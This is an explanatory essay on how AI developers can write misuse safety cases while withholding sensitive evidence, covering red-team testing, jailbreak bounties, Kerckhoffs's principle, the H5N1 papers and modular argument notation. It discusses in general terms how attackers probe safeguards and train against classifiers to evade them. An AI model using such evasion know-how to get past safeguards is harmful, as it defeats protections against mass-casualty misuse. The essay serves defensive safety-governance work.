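# Confidential Evidence and Open Review in AI Safety Cases

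## What a misuse safety case contains and why parts of it are sensitive

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and oil platforms. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One worry about these models is misuse, such as a malicious person asking for help with a biological weapon. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. The misuse argument is the part of the safety case that claims these safeguards keep the risk from malicious users acceptably low. A developer can't make that argument properly without describing the safeguards and their remaining weaknesses,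 which would also help an attacker.

### The parts of a safety case and where the practice comes from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objective is the top-level claim, which defines "safe enough". The paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together imply it. The evidence supports the smaller claims and can include test results, expert judgements and records of procedures. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and whether they can download it or only send it requests.

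A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reader otherwise. When the evidence for a claim is withheld, a strict reader should therefore treat the claim as unproven, however good the hidden evidence may be.

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Other industries mostly adopted them after disasters of their own. The destruction of the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, and *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) notes that the first was for a law requiring operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The resulting 1992 law required operators to show that they managed safety adequately and had cut the risk from major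 accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the Health and Safety Executive reported evidence of a substantial fall in risk, but it was evaluating its own regime and acknowledged that the industry had also made changes on its own initiative after the disaster. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence either way across industries, though most practitioners think safety cases are effective. A familiar failure is "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Feakins, Habli and Morgan worry in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI safety cases could fail in the same way. They object that these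 cases mostly argue from tests run just before release, whereas an aircraft maker argues from design decisions made throughout development. If they are right, a proper AI safety case would also have to cover how the developer trained the model, and so would include even more information that a company might prefer to keep confidential.

Safety cases are new in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and covers the risks of training runs rather than misuse by customers. Anthropic has published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes that report as the first document from a frontier laboratory that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control, and sets misuse aside as a different problem.

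### Accidents and adversaries

Suppose the operator of an oil platform publishes a list of its weakest welds. Nothing happens to the welds. Pressure and corrosion act on the steel exactly as they did before, and an inspector or a worried member of the crew may even spot a mistake in the list. Now suppose an AI developer publishes a list of its weakest safeguards. Anyone who wants to get past them can stop searching and go straight to the gap. (A saboteur could use the list of welds too, but the offshore regulations were written with accidents in mind.)

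An intelligent adversary also makes evidence go out of date. Once a model is released, far more people look for ways around its safeguards than during testing, and some people who mean no harm will share what they find with others who intend to cause it. A safeguard can therefore weaken even if nobody changes it. Security engineers disagree about how much secrecy protects against this.

Older industries offer limited guidance here. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields, despite attempts to join them. A misuse argument has to draw on both, because it takes its form from safety engineering but must address the kind of adversary that security engineers deal with.

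How much sensitive information a safety case reveals depends on the type of argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, from a case that relies on mitigations. An inability case reveals little about safeguards because it doesn't depend on them. But Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop being valid as models improved, and after that the case has to depend on safeguards.

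### What an example safety case has to disclose

The fullest public example of a misuse safety case is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It uses a hypothetical developer and AI assistant. The institute's plain-language summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents this safety case as one possible path among several, but the safety case is still the best guide to what a real developer would have to document.

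Its top-level claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some class of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add to that risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
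- The safeguards will in fact stay in place for as long as the assistant is on offer.

To support the claim about novices, the developer has to name the method of misuse it is most worried about and report how far the model could help someone get with it when the safeguards are switched off.

The claim about safeguards needs far more support. The developer lists its safeguards: refusal training, identity checks on users, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), account bans with reports to the police, cash rewards for anyone who finds a jailbreak (a way of phrasing or disguising a request that gets it past the safeguards), and patches every 24 hours. The developer then hires a red team to try to break through these safeguards and uses the results to estimate risk. The estimate is meaningful only if the test is at least as hard on the safeguards as real use will be. The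 developer must therefore argue that the harmful requests in the test resemble those a real attacker would make, that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than the ones customers will meet, that the testers were more skilled than novices, and that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

The last component is a plan for responding to rising risk. The hypothetical developer promises to correct matters within one month of seeing the risk climb towards the threshold, though the one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. It would be far too slow for a harm that someone could bring about in a few days. Readers therefore need to know the real response time to judge the promise, but an attacker would want to know it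 too.

In the example, some of the evidence is secret even within the company. The set of harmful requests may be too dangerous to show to the red team, so Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to substitute a milder set if it can justify the swap. They also want the real set kept from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody tunes the safeguards to those particular requests.

The other detail is the red team's knowledge of the safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues insist must at least match that of attackers. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, the testers need that description beforehand, or their results will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore has to decide what to publish before the test as well as after it. If testers haven't seen a document, their results hold only for attackers who haven't seen it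 either, and stop holding once the document leaks.

The example also relies a good deal on expert judgement. In four places, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". That is reasonable in a sketch, but a real case would include the experts' reasoning. If the developer withheld that reasoning, an outsider would see only the phrase "expert assessment".

### An invented case with seven items of evidence

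A hypothetical developer has a model that, without safeguards, could give real help to someone attempting biological harm. The developer argues that its safeguards keep such misuse low enough to offer the model to the public, and it supports this argument with seven items of evidence.

| Item | What it contains | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| A. Threat model | Who might misuse the model, and by what general route | The developer is guarding against the right people |
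| B. Capability test results | How much the model helps when its safeguards are off | How much the safeguards have to hold back |
| C. Outline of the safeguard layers | The kinds of safeguard and how they fit together | Several defences stand between a request and a harmful answer |
| D. Red-team headline result | A short statement of how the safeguards fared under attack | The safeguards work well enough |
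| E. List of residual weaknesses | Known gaps that remain when the model is deployed | The developer has counted the gaps in its estimate of risk |
| F. Detection thresholds and training data | How suspicious a request must look before a classifier reacts, and the examples it learned from | The classifiers catch what they need to catch |
| G. Time taken to detect and fix a breach | How long a successful attack goes on working | The developer can respond before serious harm follows |

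Most of these items have a direct counterpart in the example by Clymer and colleagues. The exception is item E, the list of residual weaknesses, which has no heading there. But a developer that follows their procedures will still produce such a list, because the red team keeps looking for weaknesses after launch and somebody has to record what it finds.

The items differ greatly in how much they reveal. Companies already publish outlines like item C. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection from research through to public release. Item E, by contrast, is close to a set of directions for an attacker. The more useful an item is to a critic, the more useful it tends to be to an attacker. A sceptical expert can learn little from item D, the headline result, without E and F.

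### Four readers

Members of the public would mostly read the document to decide how far to trust the company, whether to use the product, and whether to press politicians for stricter rules. Most would rely on journalists and specialists who had checked the reasoning.

An outside expert would look for flaws in the argument, such as an obvious route missing from the threat model or a red team that lacked knowledge attackers will have. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute recommends that developers show their justification to relevant third parties for critique, and sees value in publishing a version, possibly with redactions. Some experts now get closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that are to evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from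 inside the company.

A regulator reads a safety case to decide whether the developer has met its legal duties, whether to ask for more and, in some regulatory systems, whether the product may go ahead. It can often demand material that nobody else sees. Buhl and colleagues point out that if safety cases aren't fully public, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the regulator is reviewing them well. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

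The attacker reads only items E, F and G. A developer cannot publish a document to the public and the experts while keeping it from the attacker, so what the attacker could misuse limits what the open version can tell the other readers.

### Three motives for withholding

A developer may hold back a passage for security, because it would help someone get past the safeguards. It may also hold back a passage to protect a trade secret that would save a competitor work. The AI Security Institute accepts this second motive within limits, noting that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that not every party needs all of them. A developer may also want to avoid embarrassment. A list of residual weaknesses could show that the company knew of a gap and launched anyway, and a record of response times could show that a fix it promised in days took weeks.

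These motives justify different degrees of secrecy. Security is a reason to keep a passage from the public, but not from a regulator or a trustworthy expert who can store it safely. The same goes for trade secrets, as long as the reader isn't a rival and won't pass the material on. Embarrassment doesn't justify withholding a passage from anyone, and an embarrassing passage may be the one outsiders most need to read.

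Outside readers, though, cannot tell from a redaction why the company made it. There may also be more than one reason to redact the same passage. Detection thresholds and training data (item F) are useful to both attackers and competitors, and disclosing the list of weaknesses would be both dangerous and humiliating. If embarrassing information also has some security value, the company can truthfully cite security as its reason for withholding it and not mention the embarrassment.

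### The question of contestability

People outside the developer stand to lose contestability, the ability to challenge a claim, be answered, and change the outcome if they are right. Something like it can exist within a company. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 describes OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, which require a colleague to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each safety case. The training team has to respond, and any senior leader on the review can veto the run. But all of these people are insiders with access to the disputed evidence.

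Suppose the invented developer publishes items A to D and withholds E, F and G. An expert reads the headline result and suspects that it is too good, perhaps because the outline of the safeguards suggests a type of attack that the red team may not have tried. The expert would need the list of weaknesses or the details of the classifiers to prove this. The developer can reply that the withheld material answers the objection, which may be true, but the expert cannot check. The central question about partly secret safety cases is whether an expert who is right can still win the argument without the developer having to reveal the withheld material to attackers.

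## Deciding which details need to be withheld

An outside expert reading a redacted safety case may object that the secrecy doesn't protect anything. Security engineers use the term "security by obscurity" for defences that rely on attackers not knowing how they work, and many think this approach is a mistake. If the objection is right, a developer that withholds evidence loses outside criticism and gains little safety.

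### Keys and designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, which set out six principles for military ciphers. The second is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that its theft by the enemy must not cause trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put this more briefly as "The enemy knows the system," according to Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

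People who use a cipher still keep one secret, the key. If a key leaks, they pick another and are as safe as before. If they relied on a secret design instead, a leak would mean inventing a new one and replacing every machine. Cedarville University's textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering among the ways designs leak.

Petitcolas, who has put Kerckhoffs's articles online, points out that the principle requires designers to treat their method as public while they create it, but doesn't require them to publish it. An AI developer could therefore follow Kerckhoffs and still withhold part of its safety case, provided it can show that the risk would stay acceptable if that part leaked.

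Of the seven items in the invented case, item F (detection thresholds and training data) comes closest to a cipher key. The developer can change a threshold quickly, but a classifier has only a narrow range of useful thresholds, whereas a cipher has a vast number of equally good keys. If the threshold is too low, the classifier blocks biology students, and if it is too high, dangerous requests get through. The training data are less like a key because replacing them means collecting new examples and retraining the classifier.

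The other items aren't like keys. The threat model, the capability results, the outline of the safeguards and the red-team result (items A to D) describe the design or report findings about it. The time taken to fix a breach (item G) depends on the company's staff and procedures, which improve slowly. Withholding the list of residual weaknesses (item E) is the hardest to justify under Kerckhoffs's principle. Each entry is a fault in the design, and if the developer's risk estimate assumes that attackers won't find it, the developer is relying on obscurity.

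Under a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer should fix the faults rather than hide them. That is good advice where a fix exists, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the list of faults in the meantime.

### How often attackers can try, and what they learn

Military planners have their own slogan, "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article in which Peter Swire, an American law professor, set out to explain why the planners and the programmers disagree. Swire considers how much a disclosure would help attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it. Combining the two effects gives four cases.

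| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders only |

Whether a detail needs to be withheld depends largely on how often attackers can try and how much they learn each time. Swire's early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the next one has heard about it and walks round. A hidden camera stays useful for much longer, because people can pass it many times without learning where it is. The pit's owner can recover some of the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks.

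Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption again and again, so their details don't stay secret for long. Much the same seems to be true of AI safeguards. Anyone with an account can send a model many requests, and when a classifier blocks one, the refusal shows that some safeguard has reacted. If a classifier instead silently flags the conversation for a human reviewer, the attacker doesn't see that reaction, so the classifier's threshold can stay secret for longer.

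In *Security & Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on a mailing list for security specialists, Aitel (2004) argues that comparisons with physical attacks are misleading. Someone looking for flaws in a program usually has a private copy and can run it as often as they like without any defender seeing. Aitel makes an exception for web applications, which run on somebody else's machine. A model that customers can reach only through the developer's service is like a web application, because the developer can watch the attempts and ban the account. If people can download the model, the exception no longer applies and secrecy is much less useful.

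Swire's approach also requires an estimate of how much attackers learn from each attempt. Replying to a review on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. A developer and its critics could therefore disagree about which of the four cases a document belongs to.

### Harms that nobody can patch

The case for openness in software assumes that someone can repair the flaw. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers not to take that for granted. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and deliver it to users over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher published a flaw in 2003 in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some misuse of AI exploits human habits, which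 are harder still to change. Criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which no patch can remove.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing about research that people could misuse, such as work on text generators. A misuse safety case discloses weaknesses in safeguards that the developer runs on its own computers. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, these weaknesses should be fairly easy to fix, because one company can change the safeguards centrally, as it would a website.

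A superficial change can remove some weaknesses, but others lie in the fundamentals of a system. The harm may also be irreversible. If a safeguard fails for an afternoon and someone obtains instructions for a biological weapon, repairing the safeguard the next day won't take the instructions back.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who gains from a disclosure. Highly skilled attackers may find the knowledge for themselves, and the least skilled can't use it. The people in between gain most, because they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A clear list of open weaknesses could be particularly useful to the novices whom the safeguards in a misuse safety case are meant to stop, because it would substitute for the skill they lack.

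Knowledge about defences can also help people attack them. Attackers can often train an AI system against a detector until the system evades it. In tests of Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news, the articles left after its detector had filtered the output were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, and it is equally a reason to withhold item F.

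The guidance on AI safeguards from the AI Security Institute and from Clymer and colleagues allows some openness but doesn't require developers to publish weaknesses they haven't fixed.

### A worked example in exposure-days

Suppose the invented developer's red team finds a gap in a safeguard. One rough way to compare publishing the gap with keeping it secret is to calculate the exposure-days for each option, by multiplying the days until the developer fixes the gap by the chance that attackers know about it during that time. All the figures here are made up.

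| Choice | Days until fixed | Chance that attackers know | Exposure-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 90 | 0.3 | 27 |
| Publish, with a quick fix | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Publish, with a slow fix | 60 | 1 | 60 |

Publishing is better than secrecy only if it gets the gap fixed in fewer than 27 days. That threshold depends on the guess of 0.3 for the chance that attackers already knew about the gap. If the chance were 80 per cent, secrecy would result in 72 exposure-days, and publishing would be better even with the slow fix. If it were 5 per cent, secrecy would result in only 4.5 exposure-days, and a ten-day fix would be too slow to justify publishing.

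Research on ordinary software offers some evidence on this trade-off. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that became public immediately with attacks on flaws whose finders first told only the software or security companies. The data covered 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary on an LSE blog. When flaws became public immediately, attacks started and ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. But these were attacks on firms' computer systems, and a similar total would not be reassuring if a single successful attack could cause mass casualties.

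The arithmetic leaves out the severity of the harm and the number and skill of the attackers, so ten days with a hundred attackers count the same as ten days with one. It holds the chance of discovery constant, although that chance probably rises the longer the gap stays open. It also omits other companies whose models may have the same weakness and might take longer to fix it. And it leaves out the value of contestability, so a developer that relied on the arithmetic alone would never publish anything just to let outsiders check the argument.

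The calculation doesn't explain why publishing would speed up the repair, which may be its biggest omission. In software, disclosure can tell a vendor about a flaw it didn't know it had, but here the developer wrote the list and already knows about the gap. Publishing could still help by bringing in outside ideas and by putting the company under pressure, which is also why people who find software flaws often set the vendor a deadline. But suppose the developer could get the same help, and a fix in the same ten days, by showing the gap to a few trusted experts. If the chance that attackers know stayed at 0.3, the total would be 10 × 0.3 = 3 exposure-days, lower than any row in the table. This is Swire's information-sharing case, and it depends on having a safe way to share.

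### How harmless details combine

So far the developer has been judging one detail at a time, but attackers can read all the details together. Suppose the outline of the safeguards names the layers that screen each type of request, a separate results page shows that one type got through more often than the rest, and a customer notice gives the usual time between a report and a repair. An attacker could combine these statements, which seem harmless individually, to work out where to start and roughly how long a successful attack would keep working.

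The developer therefore has to review the safety case alongside its other publications, including older ones. It can't check every combination of statements, because a document with 200 statements contains 19,900 pairs alone. A reviewer would probably find more of the combinations that reveal withheld details by trying to work out those details from the public material than by reading line by line.

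The argument that a harmless-looking detail could be dangerous in combination with others is easy to abuse, since it might apply to almost any fact. A developer that withholds a detail on these grounds should be able to tell a regulator which other details it combines with and what an attacker could infer from them. Otherwise the same reasoning would justify withholding the whole document.

A case from biology shows that details can be more worrying in combination than separately. In 2011, a research group found that five genetic changes were enough to let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. Each change had already been found in natural viruses, as *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) explains, but their combined effect was new and alarming.

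### The H5N1 papers

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led that group. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had produced a different virus that also spread between ferrets. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its expert panel on research that people could misuse, whether the journals should publish the papers.

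Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes the biosecurity board's five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, a restriction it had never recommended before. Board members Berns, Casadevall and colleagues (2012) say in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* that the decision was unanimous.

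The National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) said that, alongside this advice, the government was working on secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need. Researchers monitoring wild viruses for dangerous changes would get the full results, while the public would get the general finding.

Nobody managed to set this up. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains one obstacle. Export controls normally exempt basic research, but only if the scientists share it openly. Once the two groups agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss their work freely with colleagues abroad. When the board met again, its international experts could read the papers only under special export licences, in printed copies they had to return.

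In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They favoured publishing the full results later, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* reports that they also agreed redaction wasn't viable for these two papers, and said it would be hard to quickly create a way to share the restricted parts.

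The NSABB reconsidered the papers on 29 and 30 March, after both groups had revised them. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't directly enable misuse in the near term, but the minority thought Fouchier's would. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

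It is hard to say how much the board changed its mind about the danger and how much it lost the option it preferred. Fouchier had clarified that the altered virus hadn't killed the ferrets when it spread through the air, which made the paper look less dangerous. But the board had also heard that selective sharing was impossible in practice, so it could recommend only full publication or none. Several members said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

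Outsiders couldn't fully check the reversal either, because the board relied partly on unpublished data and a classified briefing. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the presentations were one-sided in favour of publication.

Unlike the virologists, an AI developer can repair a safeguard and so make an old disclosure less dangerous. But it could easily repeat their mistake of redacting a document first and looking for a way to share it later. It needs to settle who may read the withheld part, under what rules and in which countries, before it relies on those readers to check its claims.

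### Sorting the seven items

Later in 2012, NSABB drafted more general guidance, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research*, which lists four features that may justify restricting a finding: it could lead to substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and someone could misuse the finding with little extra information and readily available skills and materials. The board left open whether a finding must have all four, and noted that one might be decisive. A developer can also use these features to decide which details of its safeguards to withhold, if it weighs them against how much a critic needs each detail.

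| Item | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Threat model | Publish | Critics can spot a missing type of attacker, and a general account gives attackers little help |
| B. Capability test results | Summarise | The overall result matters to critics, while detailed results could guide misuse |
| C. Outline of the safeguard layers | Publish | Attackers can learn much of it by probing, and the safeguards should survive its disclosure |
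| D. Red-team headline result | Publish | It is central to the argument and identifies no particular gap |
| E. List of residual weaknesses | Withhold while the gaps are open | A reader could use it at once with little extra skill |
| F. Detection thresholds and training data | Withhold | Attackers could use them to design requests that escape detection |
| G. Time taken to detect and fix a breach | Summarise | Critics need to know if the response is fast enough, but attackers could plan around exact times |

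Item B is a close call. Attackers would gain less from it than from the list of weaknesses, but results broken down by task would show which parts of a harmful project the model helps with most. The developer can instead summarize how much the model helped novices overall and explain how it measured this. The headline result in item D should come with the test conditions, such as how long the testers had and what they knew about the safeguards, because experts can't contest the result without them.

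For item G, the developer could publish an upper limit on its response time and compare it with the shortest time in which serious harm could follow. Attackers can already learn something about response times by watching how long their own methods keep working, so complete secrecy would mostly withhold the information from critics.

A developer has its own reasons to withhold too much. Swire's 2001 draft predicts that companies with monopoly power will hide more about their systems than is good for society. Frontier AI laws also limit what a company may redact. Which details are withheld has to change over time. Once the developer has fixed a weakness and tested the fix, most of the security reason for withholding that entry in item E is gone, unless another company's model still has the same weakness.

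## Arranging the argument so that sensitive evidence can be separated

The developer in the invented case has decided to publish or summarise five of its seven items and withhold the list of residual weaknesses (item E) and the detection thresholds and training data (item F). If it writes the whole safety case first and then cuts these two items, it will leave gaps wherever the argument used them. It could instead plan the argument so that everything resting directly on E and F is in a restricted module, a self-contained part that holds sensitive evidence and supports a claim stated in the public part. Engineers already have a method for dividing arguments this way, though they developed it for other reasons.

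### How engineers draw an argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and its current rules are in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). It is common in defence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

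The author starts with the claim to be proved, called a goal in GSN, and draws it as a rectangle. If the goal is too broad to prove directly, the author breaks it into smaller goals and adds a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram between the two levels, to explain why the smaller goals add up to the larger one. The author repeats this until each goal is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it, then adds a circle, called a solution, that refers to that evidence. The solution makes no claim, and its label might be just "red-team report, March".

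Other shapes record the conditions under which the argument holds. A context defines a term or limits the claim, for example to one version of a product. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unproven. Both apply to the goal they are attached to and to everything beneath it. A justification explains one choice and applies only where it is attached. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. No chain of support may lead back to where it started, because a goal would then be part of its own support.

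The standard points out that drawing an argument in GSN doesn't make it true. The diagram shows how the author thinks each claim is supported, so that a critic can object to a particular step.

The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has much the same parts under plainer names. ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guidance page for British defence projects, describes GSN and claim trees as similar techniques. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply CAE to AI, combining it with Assurance 2.0, a method that makes authors search for reasons their argument might fail. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case in CAE for attaching evidence, with no argument in between, to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. If a developer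 then withheld the evidence, readers would see only the claim. GSN also lets an author link a goal directly to evidence, so choosing one notation over the other won't prevent this.

### Modules, away goals and contracts

The idea of splitting a safety case into modules came from aircraft electronics. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) dealt with aircraft computers whose functions engineers could rearrange during the aircraft's life. The usual safety case described one fixed system, so it did not suit these computers well.

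In modular GSN, an author who wants to rely on a claim proved in another module draws an away goal, a rectangle with the other module's name in its lower part. The away goal repeats the claim word for word. The author can't break the claim down further there, because its proof is in the other module.

Each module has an interface, which lists the parts that other authors can see and use. By default, it includes the claims the module offers, any claims that still need support from elsewhere, the relevant context and assumptions, and the other modules it relies on. The author may publish a narrower interface that hides the evidence and the structure of the argument, but any claim that appears there should be accompanied by the context and assumptions behind it. If an assumption is sensitive, a developer following this rule would have to find a more general wording that is still accurate.

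A contract between modules records which claim in one supports which claim in another. The standard lists four checks for whoever writes it:

1. The claim on offer matches the claim that needs support.
2. The two claims hold in compatible contexts.
3. Everything that one module cites really exists in the other.
4. The support is sufficient.

If one module needs a property to hold seven days a week and the other proves it only for Monday to Friday, the contract between them is invalid, even if the proof is sound. According to the standard, recording context is perhaps the most critical part of using modules well.

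The standard mentions privacy, meaning commercial secrecy, as a reason for narrow interfaces. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) gives the example of protecting intellectual property when one company builds another's product into its own, and notes that an author can publish different interfaces to different parties. An AI developer could use the same feature to give the public one interface and a regulator a fuller one. But when one company buys from another, the buyer has its own reasons to check the contract between the modules. An AI developer would write both modules and the contract, so someone else would have to check it.

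### A restricted module for the invented case

The developer's argument might look like this, with R1 as the away goal:

- G1: Offering the model to the public keeps the risk from novices below the threshold.
  - G2: The threat model covers the people and routes that matter (item A).
  - G3: Without safeguards, the model would help novices by no more than a stated amount (item B, in summary).
  - G4: The safeguards delay novices for long enough to keep the risk below the threshold (items C and D, and R1).
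  - G5: The developer fixes any breach before serious harm can follow (item G, in summary).

The restricted module has to supply a claim that G4 can use. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues suggests where to divide the argument. Their red team's results become a curve showing how long someone must spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of harmful requests answered. A separate calculation, the uplift model, uses that curve to estimate risk and doesn't require details of how the testers got through.

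Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use two answers a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If the safeguards add at least 90 days, the novice needs at least 120. The developer then estimates how many people would keep trying for that long. An outsider who thinks the estimate is too low can substitute a higher one and recalculate the risk without seeing E or F.

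| Part of the interface | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Claim R1 | With release 12 of the safeguards running, and with every weakness on the list of 1 March taken into account, the safeguards add at least 90 days to a novice's attempt. |
| Assumptions | Novices have the skills and money that the public threat model describes. They can reach the model only through the developer's own service. They need about as many answers as the test set contains. They have neither the list of weaknesses nor the detection thresholds. The developer fixes breaches within its published time limit. |
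| R1 lapses if | The list or the thresholds leak. Anyone finds a way through that adds less than 90 days. The developer replaces the model, or changes the safeguards in a way the tests don't cover. Six months pass without a new test. |

If R1 lapses, G4 and G1 lose their support until the developer tests again or restricts access. Buhl and colleagues include a similar limit in their safety case sketch. Its margin covers, among other things, a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and the developer must prepare a new safety case once the margin runs out.

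The fourth assumption, that novices don't have the list or the thresholds, means the claim relies partly on security by obscurity. The developer could also estimate the delay if both leaked. If that delay were 25 days and the risk still stayed below its threshold, the developer could drop the assumption and publish the lower figure as R1. If the risk exceeded its threshold, the whole case would depend on keeping a document secret, and at least the regulator should know that.

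### Why blacking out lines is worse

Suppose the developer had instead written one continuous document and blacked out the lines about E and F. A reader who finds a black bar in the chapter on safeguards can't tell whether the hidden lines support only the claim about delay, support the claim about fixing breaches as well, or don't matter. The hidden lines may also contain an assumption that limits sentences the reader can still see. For example, the reader might see "No tester got through" but not that each tester had only an afternoon, which makes the result much less impressive.

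With separate modules, an outsider can remove R1 and see which claims still have support. G4 loses its support, and therefore so does G1, but the other three claims depend on evidence that the developer has published, at least in summary. The separation also limits how the developer can respond to critics. If an expert objects that the threat model leaves out a type of attacker, the developer can't reply that the restricted module covers it, because the published argument shows no link from that module to G2. The developer would have to add the link and publish the claim it relies on.

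Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals for separate safety cases covering stages such as a model's early training, arguing that parts of a complex system interact in ways that separate documents do not capture. The same objection applies to separating sensitive evidence, because a weakness that looks minor in the restricted module might matter a great deal when combined with a particular route in the threat model. At least one reviewer therefore needs to read both modules together.

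### How much confidence partial sight allows

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) starts by observing that some doubt remains in a typical safety case, even when most of it is well supported. A reader who sees only part of the evidence has more doubt, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much more.

Suppose an outside expert has 0.95 confidence in the public module but can't see the evidence for the restricted one, and so puts confidence in it anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95. Multiplying the two would give a confidence between 0.475 and about 0.90 that both modules hold, but that assumes the doubts about them are independent. They may not be, because the same red team may have produced both the published headline result and the withheld evidence, in which case poor work by that team could undermine both modules.

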